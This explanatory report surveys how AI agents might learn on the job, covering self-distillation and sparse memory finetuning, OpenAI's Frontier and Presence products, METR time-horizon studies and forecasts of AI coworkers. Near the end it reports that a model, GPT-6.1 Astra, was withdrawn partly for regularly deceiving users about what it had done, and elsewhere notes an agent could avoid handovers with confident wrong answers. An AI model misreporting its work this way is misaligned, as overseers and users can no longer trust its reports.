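This average is zero when seeing the example would make no difference. The method therefore moves in-context learning into the weights, until the student behaves as if it had just read an example. It should cause less forgetting because the teacher is the same model and answers in much the same way. In one test, a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way moved almost twice as far from the original as the teacher did.

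Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on three skills separately. They measured its average score on six general tests of reasoning, knowledge, programming and following instructions.

| | Chemistry | General tests | Using tools | General tests | Medicine | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
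| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better and did far less damage to the model's other abilities. The worst loss, which the averages hide, came after ordinary training on chemistry, when the score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3. A firm that tested only chemistry would have missed this. With self-distillation, the score still fell, but only to 66.8. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model the three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier ones, while under ordinary fine-tuning the model quickly lost each skill once training on the next began.

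They also tested whether the model could learn new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. They used GPT-5 to turn the articles into practice questions with answers. The model could answer none of the test questions beforehand. After self-distillation it answered 89% fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9% after training on the articles as plain text. Without any of this training, it answered 91% when the right article was always in its context. A real search would sometimes miss the article, so self-distillation came close to the best that retrieval could do. The self-distilled model also answered 98% of indirect questions correctly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

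When the teacher saw the article but not the worked answer, the result fell from 89% to 75%, so a firm can't simply train on its documents without preparing worked answers. Self-distillation also took about 2.5 times as much computing and four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It depends on the model being good at in-context learning, and the smallest version tested learned less from it than from ordinary fine-tuning, while the larger ones learned more. Some trained models also began answers with "Based on the text" when there was no text, because the teacher had done so.

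Workplace records usually contain finished work without the reasoning behind it, but one promising result suggests that a model can still learn from such data. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons before it answers, on medical questions whose answers did not show the reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation instead raised accuracy to 43.7%.

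But the medical data contained about 20,000 examples, and all the experiments used expert or carefully checked answers. Shenfeld and colleagues leave noisy examples and users' conversations to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages instead of a correct answer. This method may suit an agent better, since workplaces produce complaints and failed attempts more readily than correct answers.

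### Changing only a few memory slots

In the toy example, the new fact damaged the old one because the two had to share a weight. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave the model many more places to store information and changed very few of them at a time.

One method replaces part of one layer in the middle of a model with a pool of a million memory slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a value, which is what it contributes. For each token, the model finds the slots whose keys match best and combines their values. This resembles attention, except that the keys and values are weights learned in training, not computed from text in the context.

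Some slots help with almost everything, such as grammar, and changing them would cause forgetting. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses a lot and other text seldom uses. It scores each slot as

(slot's share of all uses in the new text) × log [(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a comparison set, and n is how many of those use the slot. Suppose N is 1,000. A slot with 5% of the uses in the new text that also appears in 999 ordinary batches scores 0.00005. One with only 1% of the uses that appears in nine ordinary batches scores 0.046, almost a thousand times as much. The training changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the main test, and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

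Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. They reworded each fact many times because a single sentence is very little to train on. They then used a separate set of general questions to measure how much the model had forgotten. Its score fell by 89% after fine-tuning all the weights, by 71% with an adapter, and by 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

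The main practical objection was that the model needed a memory layer from the start, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such layers to models after their original training, and also found little forgetting. There is still little evidence that the method can teach a model anything beyond facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval already handles facts well, and say their larger aim is for agents to use experience to get better at work such as programming.

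Rewording a fact produces more training examples of it, but 64 rewordings of an ambiguous correction such as "put Porto first" are no clearer than the original. Training on them would make one interpretation permanent.

### Compressing a long context into trained numbers

Two other methods use training to replace a long context. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model keeps learning as it reads. It predicts each next token and adjusts some of its weights when the text arrives, which compresses what it has read into those weights. Earlier training prepares the model to learn well from these updates. The time needed to generate each new token stays the same however long the text is, and with 128,000 tokens the method ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention. However, the compression may lose exact wording that a legal agent could need months later.

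*Cartridges* (2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a set of keys and values to represent a collection of documents. This set is much smaller than storing keys and values for every token, and the software loads it whenever someone asks about the documents. The training data consists of questions that the model makes up and answers. Some are about a single detail, while others require combining a document with outside knowledge, such as a question about the spouse of a chief executive named in the document.

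A firm would pay for this training once and save on every later question about the same documents, but it would need to update the cartridge when the documents changed. The idea has also reached industry. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* lists among Engram's founders Sabri Eyuboglu, who worked on Cartridges, and Jessy Lin, who led the work on sparse memory.

### Whether to keep what an agent learns in weights or text

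People don't keep most of what they know about their jobs in notes. Downes (2026) argues in *What is agent memory?* that in a person "the model is the memory", because the brain never stops learning, whereas continuously training an AI model would currently take too much energy and computing power. Because people keep learning, practice makes them faster. By her fiftieth report, Marta notices that a figure is odd before she can say why, and she no longer looks up what the columns mean. An agent that relies on notes still reads the same explanation of the columns in week fifty.

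Training a model on a workplace's notes saves the cost of rereading them, but that saving can be small. An agent that reads 5,000 tokens of notes before each weekly report reads 260,000 tokens a year, which would cost very little. If an agent reads the same notes before answering each of 10,000 questions a day, it reads 50 million tokens a day, and training may be cheap by comparison.

Training a model's weights makes more sense for skills than for facts. Lin and colleagues doubt that retrieval suits reasoning and programming, because the right past experience is hard to find when a new problem only partly resembles an old one. In puzzle experiments by Lenton and colleagues, an adapter helped with unfamiliar rules and notes did not, which supports this view. Engram's agents also seem to have learned the skill of judging what to read and when to stop, while the facts stayed in text.

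One drawback of training a model's weights on one person is the shortage of data, which is worst for the preferences people find hardest to describe. Many skills are common to a whole firm, however, so the firm can combine everyone's data, though it then has to consider who is allowed to know what. The invented law firm has 46 clients, and a real one may have clients who are suing each other. A firm can keep one client's notes from agents working for another, but if it trains one set of weights on both clients' documents, it can't be sure which details will appear in the model's answers.

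Mistakes are also much easier to correct when the information is stored as text. Harvey shows lawyers what its assistant has saved about them and lets them edit or delete each memory. A firm can delete everything a personal adapter has learned just as easily, by throwing the adapter away. Removing one thing it learned is harder, and usually means retraining it without the examples responsible. Sparse memory might eventually help, since Lin and colleagues found that changing as few as 25 slots could be enough to teach one fact. Restoring those slots' old values might remove the fact, unless later training had reused the same slots.

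Each trained copy also needs its own tests. Shenfeld and colleagues found the collapse in instruction-following only because they tested abilities unrelated to chemistry. A firm with 1,000 personal adapters would have to run such tests 1,000 times after each round of training, or accept that some copies have become worse without anyone noticing.

With Engram's approach, a firm that replaces its base model has to train a new adapter, because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. The firm can still use its notes, which account for most of the cost. Repeating the training would cost another 5–30% of what the notes did. A busy firm could afford that every few months if the training really pays for itself within days. A firm that had put all its knowledge into the weights would lose much more, unless it had kept the documents and practice questions.

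None of these 2026 studies compares trained memory with written notes on the same workplace tasks at equal cost. Engram's main results compare notes alone with notes plus training, so the trained agent cost more. Shenfeld and colleagues come closest, with their trained model scoring 89% and perfect retrieval 91%, but their questions were about natural disasters and the two methods did not have equal budgets. Lenton and colleagues compared notes against an adapter, but on puzzles rather than workplace tasks. It is therefore unclear whether a firm with a fixed budget should spend more of it on training or on better notes.

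For Marta's report, notes are clearly better for facts that may change next month, like the late tickets in Porto. Her sense of how worrying a bad number should sound is a better candidate for training because she can't write it down, but she produces only one example a week. The firm could train a shared adapter on reports from all its managers, much as PLUME does with its users. The agent would then learn how the firm's managers tend to write about bad news, but it would still have only her few edits from which to learn how she differs from them.

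## OpenAI Frontier and the onboarding of agents in companies

An agent can learn only from records it can open and people it can reach, and in a large firm someone has to arrange that access. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build and run AI coworkers, and presented it as a form of onboarding. In *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (2026), OpenAI says it looked at how firms teach new employees their internal language, give them feedback and grant them limited access, and decided that agents need the same. It also says that what slows firms down "isn't model intelligence, it's how agents are built and run in their organizations". If so, better access and clearer rules would help more than better memory and training.

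### The parts of Frontier

| Part | What it provides | What a new employee gets |
|---|---|---|
| Business context | Connections to data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications | Someone to explain where things are and what the firm's terms mean |
| Agent execution | A place to work with files, run code and use tools, with memories of past work | A computer, and experience |
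| Evaluation and optimisation | Scores for the agent's work, which people and agents use to improve it | A manager's feedback |
| Identity and permissions | A separate identity for each agent, with explicit limits and a log of its actions | A login and a job description |

The shared connections address a complaint that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, had in her previous job as head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. She said her teams spent months integrating each AI tool they chose, and because the tools could not exchange information, the result was "silos upon silos" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*). With Frontier, a firm should have to connect its support database only once, and every agent, including those from other vendors, could then use the connection.

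OpenAI has published little about how the evaluation works. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, infers from promotional pictures that a firm can compare an agent's output with known correct answers or have a language model judge qualities such as politeness. Marta could easily check a refund total against a known answer. It is less clear how she would score whether a bad number sounds as worrying as it should.

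OpenAI is equally vague about how the agents' memories work. It says that agents turn past interactions into "useful context", which suggests that the memories are stored as text and the model's weights don't change. Anthropic has said more about the equivalent features of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents, which are shared notes and dreaming. A firm that buys either company's product can expect the usual problems with outdated notes.

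### A refund under a changed policy

Suppose Marta's firm cuts its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 October. A customer in Porto orders a sofa on 2 October, receives it on 20 October, and asks for a refund on 10 November. An agent has to decide whether to pay.

The agent needs the current rule. Marta announced the new policy in an email, but the old one is still in the shared drive, and the support team still promises 60 days in its template reply. An agent connected to all three places can see the contradiction, but access alone doesn't establish which rule applies. In October 2026 OpenAI retired a set of connectors that kept synchronised copies of company files, and told customers to use apps that read Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams in real time, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). That should mean fewer outdated copies, but an agent can still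 find an old policy that nobody deleted.

OpenAI's later product for this kind of work, Presence, relies on people to decide the rules in advance. *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (2026) describes agents that handle specific jobs, such as billing problems and insurance claims, under policies that the customer's own staff set. According to OpenAI's help page for Presence, an agent doesn't become ready for real work "simply by ingesting documents", but also needs scoping, integration, testing, review and approval.

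The agent then needs access to the order and to the system that pays refunds. A Presence agent gets only the knowledge and access that its job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake or an attack. But someone has to know beforehand what the job requires. If they connect the order records but not the delivery records, the agent cannot look up when the sofa arrived, and may not recognise that the date matters.

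Knowing who decides is easier to automate. The firm lists what the agent may do alone, what needs approval, and when a person should take over. For example, the agent might refer a €900 refund to Marta with a draft reply. An amount is a clearer limit than "Ask me about anything unusual", which requires the agent to recognise what is unusual in a firm it barely knows.

Sofas often reach Porto weeks late, so the shop there counts the 30 days for a refund from delivery, although the written policy counts them from the order. The customer is nine days too late under the policy but has nine days left under the shop's custom, which nobody has written down.

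Testing could make this worse. Before a Presence agent goes live, the firm runs simulated conversations, and graders check, among other things, whether the agent followed policy. They would mark a refusal as correct and fail an agent that still applied the 60-day rule and paid the customer, even though the shop wants the customer paid.

After launch, OpenAI relies on real conversations and handovers to people to reveal such gaps. Codex, its coding agent, examines these records and proposes changes, which the firm's staff test and approve. If the customer complains and the Porto manager overrules the agent, Codex can find the disagreement in the records, but if the customer accepts the refusal, the conversation looks like a success.

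### What the vendor's engineers do

A person setting up the agent could have learned about Porto by asking the staff there, and AI companies now employ many people to ask such questions. These forward-deployed engineers work for the vendor but inside the customer's organisation. At Frontier's launch, an OpenAI spokesperson told TechTarget (*OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*) that Frontier was not yet a generally available packaged product, and that engineers would probably have to do custom work to fit it to each customer's systems. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Forward Deployed Engineer* in London describes a job that runs from finding out what the customer needs to putting the finished system into use, with up to half the time spent travelling.

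In *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, describes a project for a Japanese customer that is using AI to replace old software. Moving a single system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An engineer may spend a day with the payments team learning what has to keep working, then spend the next day turning the answers into tests that the new software must pass. Part of this work is onboarding on the model's behalf, because the engineer collects what employees know and puts it into a form that software can use.

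OpenAI began with two such engineers in 2025 and had around 140 by August 2026. It had also set up a separate business for the work, with more than $4 billion of initial investment, according to *OpenAI launches the OpenAI Deployment Company* (2026). Jarvis put the new firm's staff at about 200. Among competitors, Anthropic is building a services company for mid-sized businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026), and TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?* reports that Amazon's cloud business is putting $1 billion into a similar organisation.

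The cost determines which jobs can have this kind of onboarding. *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026) gives a median advertised salary of more than $188,000, so two engineers for three months would cost about $94,000 in salary alone. Over the first year, that is about 9 cents a call for a support line with a million calls a year, but about $1,800 for each of Marta's weekly reports.

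So onboarding is far from automatic in the large projects that OpenAI promotes most. How far is harder to say, because the engineers also redesign the customer's procedures, write ordinary software and help their employer keep the customer. Fore reports that job postings for them rose more than 1,000% in a year, but this may reflect more customers and no change in the work each one needs. Jarvis says the engineers aim to make themselves unnecessary. Engineer-days per project would show whether they are succeeding.

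### Learning from workplace conversation

An agent might also learn about Porto by reading what people there write to each other. Jaime DeLanghe, chief product officer of the workplace chat company Slack, argues for this in Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*. She joined Slack in 2017 to help turn conversation into institutional knowledge, but says the company's early research found that this didn't happen. Messages piled up and people kept repeating themselves because nobody could read everything, whereas an agent can.

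Slack advises asking an agent why people made a decision and what has changed since, as well as what they decided. Most databases don't contain all of this. The order system shows that Porto paid a refund on day 39, but a message in the shop's channel may explain that the sofa came late again.

But the explanation has less authority than a policy. One message shows only what one employee did, perhaps against the rules. If the agent treats it as permission, it may apply Porto's custom to every shop. But if it ignores everything without official approval, it will learn only what the documents already contain. A sensible agent would ask Marta about the message.

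Chat also covers only what people write where the agent can read it. DeLanghe recommends making channels public by default, because no agent can read the private ones. She thinks that, apart from truly sensitive material, people mostly use private messages because they dislike others seeing unfinished work. But agents could give them another reason. An employee who quietly bends the return policy for good customers may not want an agent permanently reading the channel and able to reconstruct what happened, and unwritten exceptions are often ones that employees would rather keep quiet.

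OpenAI's products now combine the two routes. Since 29 September 2026, OpenAI's business customers have been able to ask ChatGPT questions inside Slack and Microsoft Teams, where it can use the company tools that an administrator has connected. Everyone in a shared conversation sees its replies, so a firm has to consider who will be present as well as what the agent may read. If the connected account can open the finance records, a shop assistant's harmless question could reveal a confidential figure to everyone in the channel.

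Slack sells the software that this approach depends on, and Anthropic published the interview on its own site. But DeLanghe acknowledges that connecting the use of such tools to better business results still takes "a lot of leaps of faith".

### What customers are said to have gained

OpenAI is less cautious. Its launch post for Frontier credits agents with several large gains at customers it doesn't name:

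- A manufacturer cut its production optimisation work from six weeks to one day.
- An investment company gave its salespeople over 90% more time with customers.
- An energy producer raised output by up to 5%, worth more than $1 billion in revenue.
- Engineers who had spent about four hours finding the cause of each failed hardware test now need a few minutes.

Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* adds a technology company that said it saved 1,500 hours a month in product development.

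Most of these figures lack a baseline. A 90% increase in salespeople's time with customers would be nine extra hours a week if they had started at ten, but only 1.8 if they had started at two. The 1,500 hours equal the work of about nine full-time employees, which would matter far more in a department of 50 than in one of 5,000. The energy producer's agents "helped" to raise output, so other changes contributed too, and OpenAI doesn't say how much. The hardware example is better because it gives the time taken before and after.

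The evidence doesn't show that Frontier's onboarding functions produced any of these gains. OpenAI introduces the first three as results from its work with businesses over the past few years, and TechTarget reports that the goal for Frontier's six initial customers was to match those results. The agents behind the results may have learned a lot about their firms, or engineers may have built them so carefully that they had little left to learn.

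OpenAI gives a more specific example from its own telephone support line. It says that a Presence agent resolves 75% of the problems people call about without human help, and that changes proposed by Codex cut handovers to staff by 15 percentage points in ten days. The drop in handovers is evidence that the agent improved on the job, although OpenAI's launch team also worked on it. The drop would be stronger evidence if OpenAI also reported how many callers rang again about the same problem, since an agent can also avoid a handover by giving a confident wrong answer.

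Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, plays a similar role for Anthropic. Its manager Yusuke Kaji spoke at the Tokyo event, in a session on getting Managed Agents into everyday use. Firms that agree to appear at a vendor's event are probably among its most satisfied customers, so even accurate results from them are a poor guide to what a typical firm would gain.

### Where these products stood in late 2026

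In November 2026 OpenAI still sold Frontier with support from engineers. Frontier's product page lists uses in energy, banking and other industries but gives no number of customers. Presence was available only to selected firms, and OpenAI or a partner managed the deployment. Simpler products that need no engineers had spread faster. Since September, teams using ChatGPT Enterprise have been able to share a recurring task, such as a weekly project update, and any authorised colleague can edit its instructions. Marta's firm could set up her report this way, and finance could add the rule about the refund total itself.

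The more ambitious of these products is dots, which OpenAI also launched on 29 September. A dot is an agent that runs continuously on its own cloud computer. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps and carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, a dot learns its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards as they work together. By 2 December OpenAI had switched dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, as it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

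Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises an early test by Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer. His dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his calendar, drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy, and answered a bookkeeper's questions. It also helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents. These are ordinary office tasks that depend on one firm's records, and the dot did them without an engineer spending three months on preparation, though Newton had tested it only briefly.

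Evidence about larger firms is mostly indirect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said its business with companies doubled in the third quarter, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports from Reuters. OpenAI's economists found that between April and November, weekly requests to its strongest models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. These figures show that firms are buying more AI and using it for harder questions, but not how many have moved an agent from a trial into a continuing role.

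People who follow this market from outside the AI companies mostly name integration as the obstacle. Paul Farnsworth, president of the technology careers site Dice, told Fore that firms struggle to connect models to their own data, systems and ways of working. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* attributes the rush for deployed engineers to immature deployments and the complexity of managing agents. Both are informed opinions rather than counts of what stopped particular projects.

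### Whether the firm is the bottleneck

OpenAI's explanation of slow progress has much to support it. The agent in the refund case could reason perfectly and still fail, because the policy was in three places, it had no access to the delivery records, and nobody had told it about Porto. Liability adds to the problem, because a firm can discipline an employee who pays out money wrongly, but when an agent does so, the blame falls on whoever approved the agent. That person has a strong reason to limit the agent's access, which makes it less useful.

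But people join badly organised firms every day and cope. A new member of the support team finds the same three versions of the policy and asks a colleague which one is right. Firms don't need engineers to spend three months connecting a new accountant to the company. Patel relies on this comparison to reject slow adoption as an excuse, and it applies fairly strongly to Frontier. If a model were as good as a capable newcomer at asking colleagues questions and remembering the answers, a firm could give it a login and a manager and skip most of the preparation.

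Scale weakens the comparison, though. Suppose Porto's kind of exception applies to 2% of refund requests. A new employee who handles 30 requests a day will see about three such cases a week, and a colleague may well overhear. An agent that handles 3,000 a day will wrongly refuse 60 customers on its first day. A firm would be right to test the agent much more thoroughly than the employee, even if the two were equally able.

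Newton's test avoided most of the organisational obstacles, because he could grant access to his own records, made the decisions himself and was there to notice mistakes. The agent coped with scattered documents much as a newcomer would. This supports OpenAI's view that models are already good enough for a fair amount of office work, at least where one person holds all the authority and most of the unwritten knowledge.

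But tidier records would not prevent some of the failures OpenAI has had. In the Japanese project, one model kept making simple mistakes when it translated old code, and the engineers had to ask OpenAI's researchers to train it further on such examples. In September the company scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, which meant that a manager couldn't safely leave it alone with a task.

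*The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's economists, compares how much GPT-5.6 had improved on typical tasks for each of 19 kinds of department with how fast those departments' use of the strongest models grew. If ability were the main limit on use, use should have grown most where ability did. The correlation was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), so improvement accounted for about 12% of the variation in growth (0.34² ≈ 0.12). With only 19 departments, even this correlation could be due to chance. The tasks were also self-contained, so they left out the local knowledge that an agent would have to acquire.

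Deployment records could better distinguish the two explanations. If firms are the bottleneck, the second agent in a department should need far less of the engineers' time than the first, because the connections, permissions and policies are already in place. If models are the bottleneck, that time should stay high for each new job and fall when a better model arrives.

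## Familiarity with a codebase and forecasts of when AI coworkers arrive

It is hard to measure how much knowing a workplace helps, but in software, researchers can compare how someone who knows a project and someone who doesn't handle the same task. METR, which tests what AI agents can do, tried this on a project of its own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the project's maintainers, who look after its code, resolved issues (reported faults or requests for changes) 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. The contractors were skilled professionals but had never worked on this codebase.

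The sample was tiny. Kwa and colleagues used five issues, split one in two, and timed both groups on only four of the resulting tasks.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1.0 |
| Correct the weights in a statistical step | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Fix one half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1.0 |
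| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

A score of 1 means the solution could go into the project unchanged, and 0.25 means it needed changes first.

The ratios vary a good deal, but the differences are all between 64 and 93 minutes. Unfamiliarity may therefore add a roughly fixed amount of time to a task rather than multiply its length. That amount would be about 80 minutes, the time a newcomer needs to work out where things are. Kwa and colleagues also timed contractors on six public issues that came with estimates of how long an engineer who had spent a few hours in the code would take. The four issues estimated at under 15 minutes took the contractors 8 to 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours took two to three hours, as expected. If the added time is fixed, a contractor would take only about a third longer than a maintainer on a four-hour task.

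People learn a codebase once and are faster on their next issue. An agent that keeps nothing between sessions has to learn it again every time, although it reads much faster than a person.

Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, such as DVC, which tracks data files. The models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, knew the tools but had trouble with the wider codebase. A maintainer added simple comments to ten files in five minutes, but none of the three models managed it in about 30 attempts.

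### A measure based on newcomers

METR's best-known measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is the time a person needs, not the time the agent takes. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's horizon, and β describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

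METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its task lengths mostly on contractors who are new to the task, so it recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knows the project might need much less time.

OpenAI's o1, for example, had a horizon of 39 minutes. With β set to 1 for simplicity, its predicted success rate on the four tasks above is 83% using the maintainers' times and 31% using the contractors' times. Its actual average score was 43%, counting partial credit. Kwa and colleagues also concluded that contractors' times were the better guide to what models could do.

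A long horizon is therefore easy to misread. If unfamiliarity multiplies the time a task takes by 5 to 18, a 16-hour horizon corresponds to between 53 minutes and about three hours of a maintainer's work. If it instead adds 80 minutes, the same horizon corresponds to more than 14 hours.

Forecasts also depend on whether unfamiliarity with a job multiplies the time a task takes or adds a fixed amount. Kwa and colleagues estimated that agents would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, around mid-2029 if horizons kept doubling about every seven months. They chose a month partly because new hires often start to become useful around then, so an agent with that horizon might be able to pick up context as an employee does. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as people who already know the job, agents would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months, to match the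 experienced workers. If unfamiliarity instead adds 80 minutes, it would hardly matter in a month's work.

But a month-long programming task with full instructions differs from a month in a job. METR's tasks involve no colleagues, so an agent could do well on all of them without asking anyone a question. Kwa and colleagues also found that agents often failed to look for information they needed. In one task, a file explained how to use a piece of software, but the agents typically guessed and read the file only after getting an error. Marta's agent could likewise send the wrong Porto figure when the explanation was in a shared folder.

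METR's tasks also can't show very well whether agents are on course for a one-month horizon. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and since May it has warned that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

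### Developers with AI on their own projects

A person's familiarity with a project can also reduce how much AI helps them. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average, according to a summary on the mathematics website 3blue1brown. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an error range of 2% to 39%. METR thought one likely reason was that the tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects. Another was that developers who knew their code so well had less to gain from help.

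METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part the first time now needed 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants needed 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them chose not to submit some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

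The follow-up provides little evidence that missing project knowledge was the main obstacle. The ten returning developers presumably still had far more project knowledge than the tools, so if they really went from being slower with AI to being faster, the most likely reason is that the tools improved. AI seems to have helped the new participants less, even though some of them worked on smaller and less mature projects, where the tools should be missing less unwritten knowledge. This comparison is only weak evidence because the error ranges overlap so much.

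Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of withheld tasks. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The design compares models fairly, but a task that METR chooses is likely to be new to everyone, so the design can't show how much familiarity with a codebase helps.

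### When an agent repays its set-up

Whether a firm should take on an agent depends partly on how much supervision the agent needs once it has been working for a while. Ignoring the cost of running it, the number of tasks needed to break even is

set-up time / (time by hand − supervision time)

Suppose setting up an agent takes 40 hours and a task takes 2 hours by hand. If the agent retains corrections and supervision falls to 0.5 hours per task, each task saves 1.5 hours. The user then recovers the set-up time after 27 tasks, which is about six months for Marta's weekly report. If the agent keeps repeating its mistakes and supervision stays at 1.8 hours, each task saves 0.2 hours, and recovering the set-up time takes 200 tasks, or almost four years.

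Supervision would fall to 0.5 hours gradually. Suppose it starts at 1.8 hours, and each task removes a tenth of the remaining excess over 0.5. The firm would then break even after 36 tasks, compared with 27 if the agent learned instantly and 200 if it never learned. Whether corrections last therefore matters much more than how quickly the agent learns.

Mistakes that nobody catches can prevent the agent from ever breaking even. If one task in 20 contains an error that takes ten hours to fix, this adds an average of half an hour per task. With 0.5 hours of supervision per task, the agent then needs 40 tasks to break even, but with 1.8 hours it loses 0.3 hours per task on average and never breaks even.

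Very short tasks may not be worth delegating. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution. If a maintainer could do a task in five minutes and has to redo every failed attempt, the agent saves time only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. For a four-hour task, 3.5 minutes of grading would hardly matter. The people who know a workplace best therefore have the least reason to delegate small tasks, which agents do most reliably.

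### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of AI coworkers are hard to compare because they predict different things. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI, as his drop-in remote worker, would arrive by 2027. Patel gave even odds for two separate abilities in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. That December he wrote on the podcast's site that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Thomas Kwa published a simple model of AI research on METR's site in February 2026. In November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel hosted.

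| Forecast made | By | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | AGI, as a drop-in remote worker | Plausibly by 2027 |
| June 2025 | Patel | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | 2028 |
| June 2025 | Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | 2032 |
| December 2025 | Patel | Human-level continual learning | 2030–2035 |
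| February 2026 | Kwa | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| November 2026 | Patel | AI at least matches the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

Aschenbrenner expected earlier models to take so much work to integrate that drop-in workers might arrive before firms had finished, and AI's economic value would then jump. The 40 hours of set-up in the break-even example would shrink to almost nothing, and an agent would be worth having from its first task. With a year left before the end of 2027, OpenAI is still sending engineers to customers to do this set-up.

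In June 2025, Patel gave one date for when AI would be able to do the taxes and another, four years later, for when it would learn on the job. Doing the taxes means chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices, which takes persistence and skill with a computer but not six months' experience of the business. In December he gave a range around the same date for learning on the job, so his estimate had barely changed.

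Patel's summary of the November debate doesn't define full automation. If it means that AI can do every job, including physical ones, then 2040 is the date for automating the last jobs, and AI coworkers could be common in offices years earlier. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, put the chance above 50%.

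### What changed Patel's mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Progress in mathematics impressed him most. In 2024, models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

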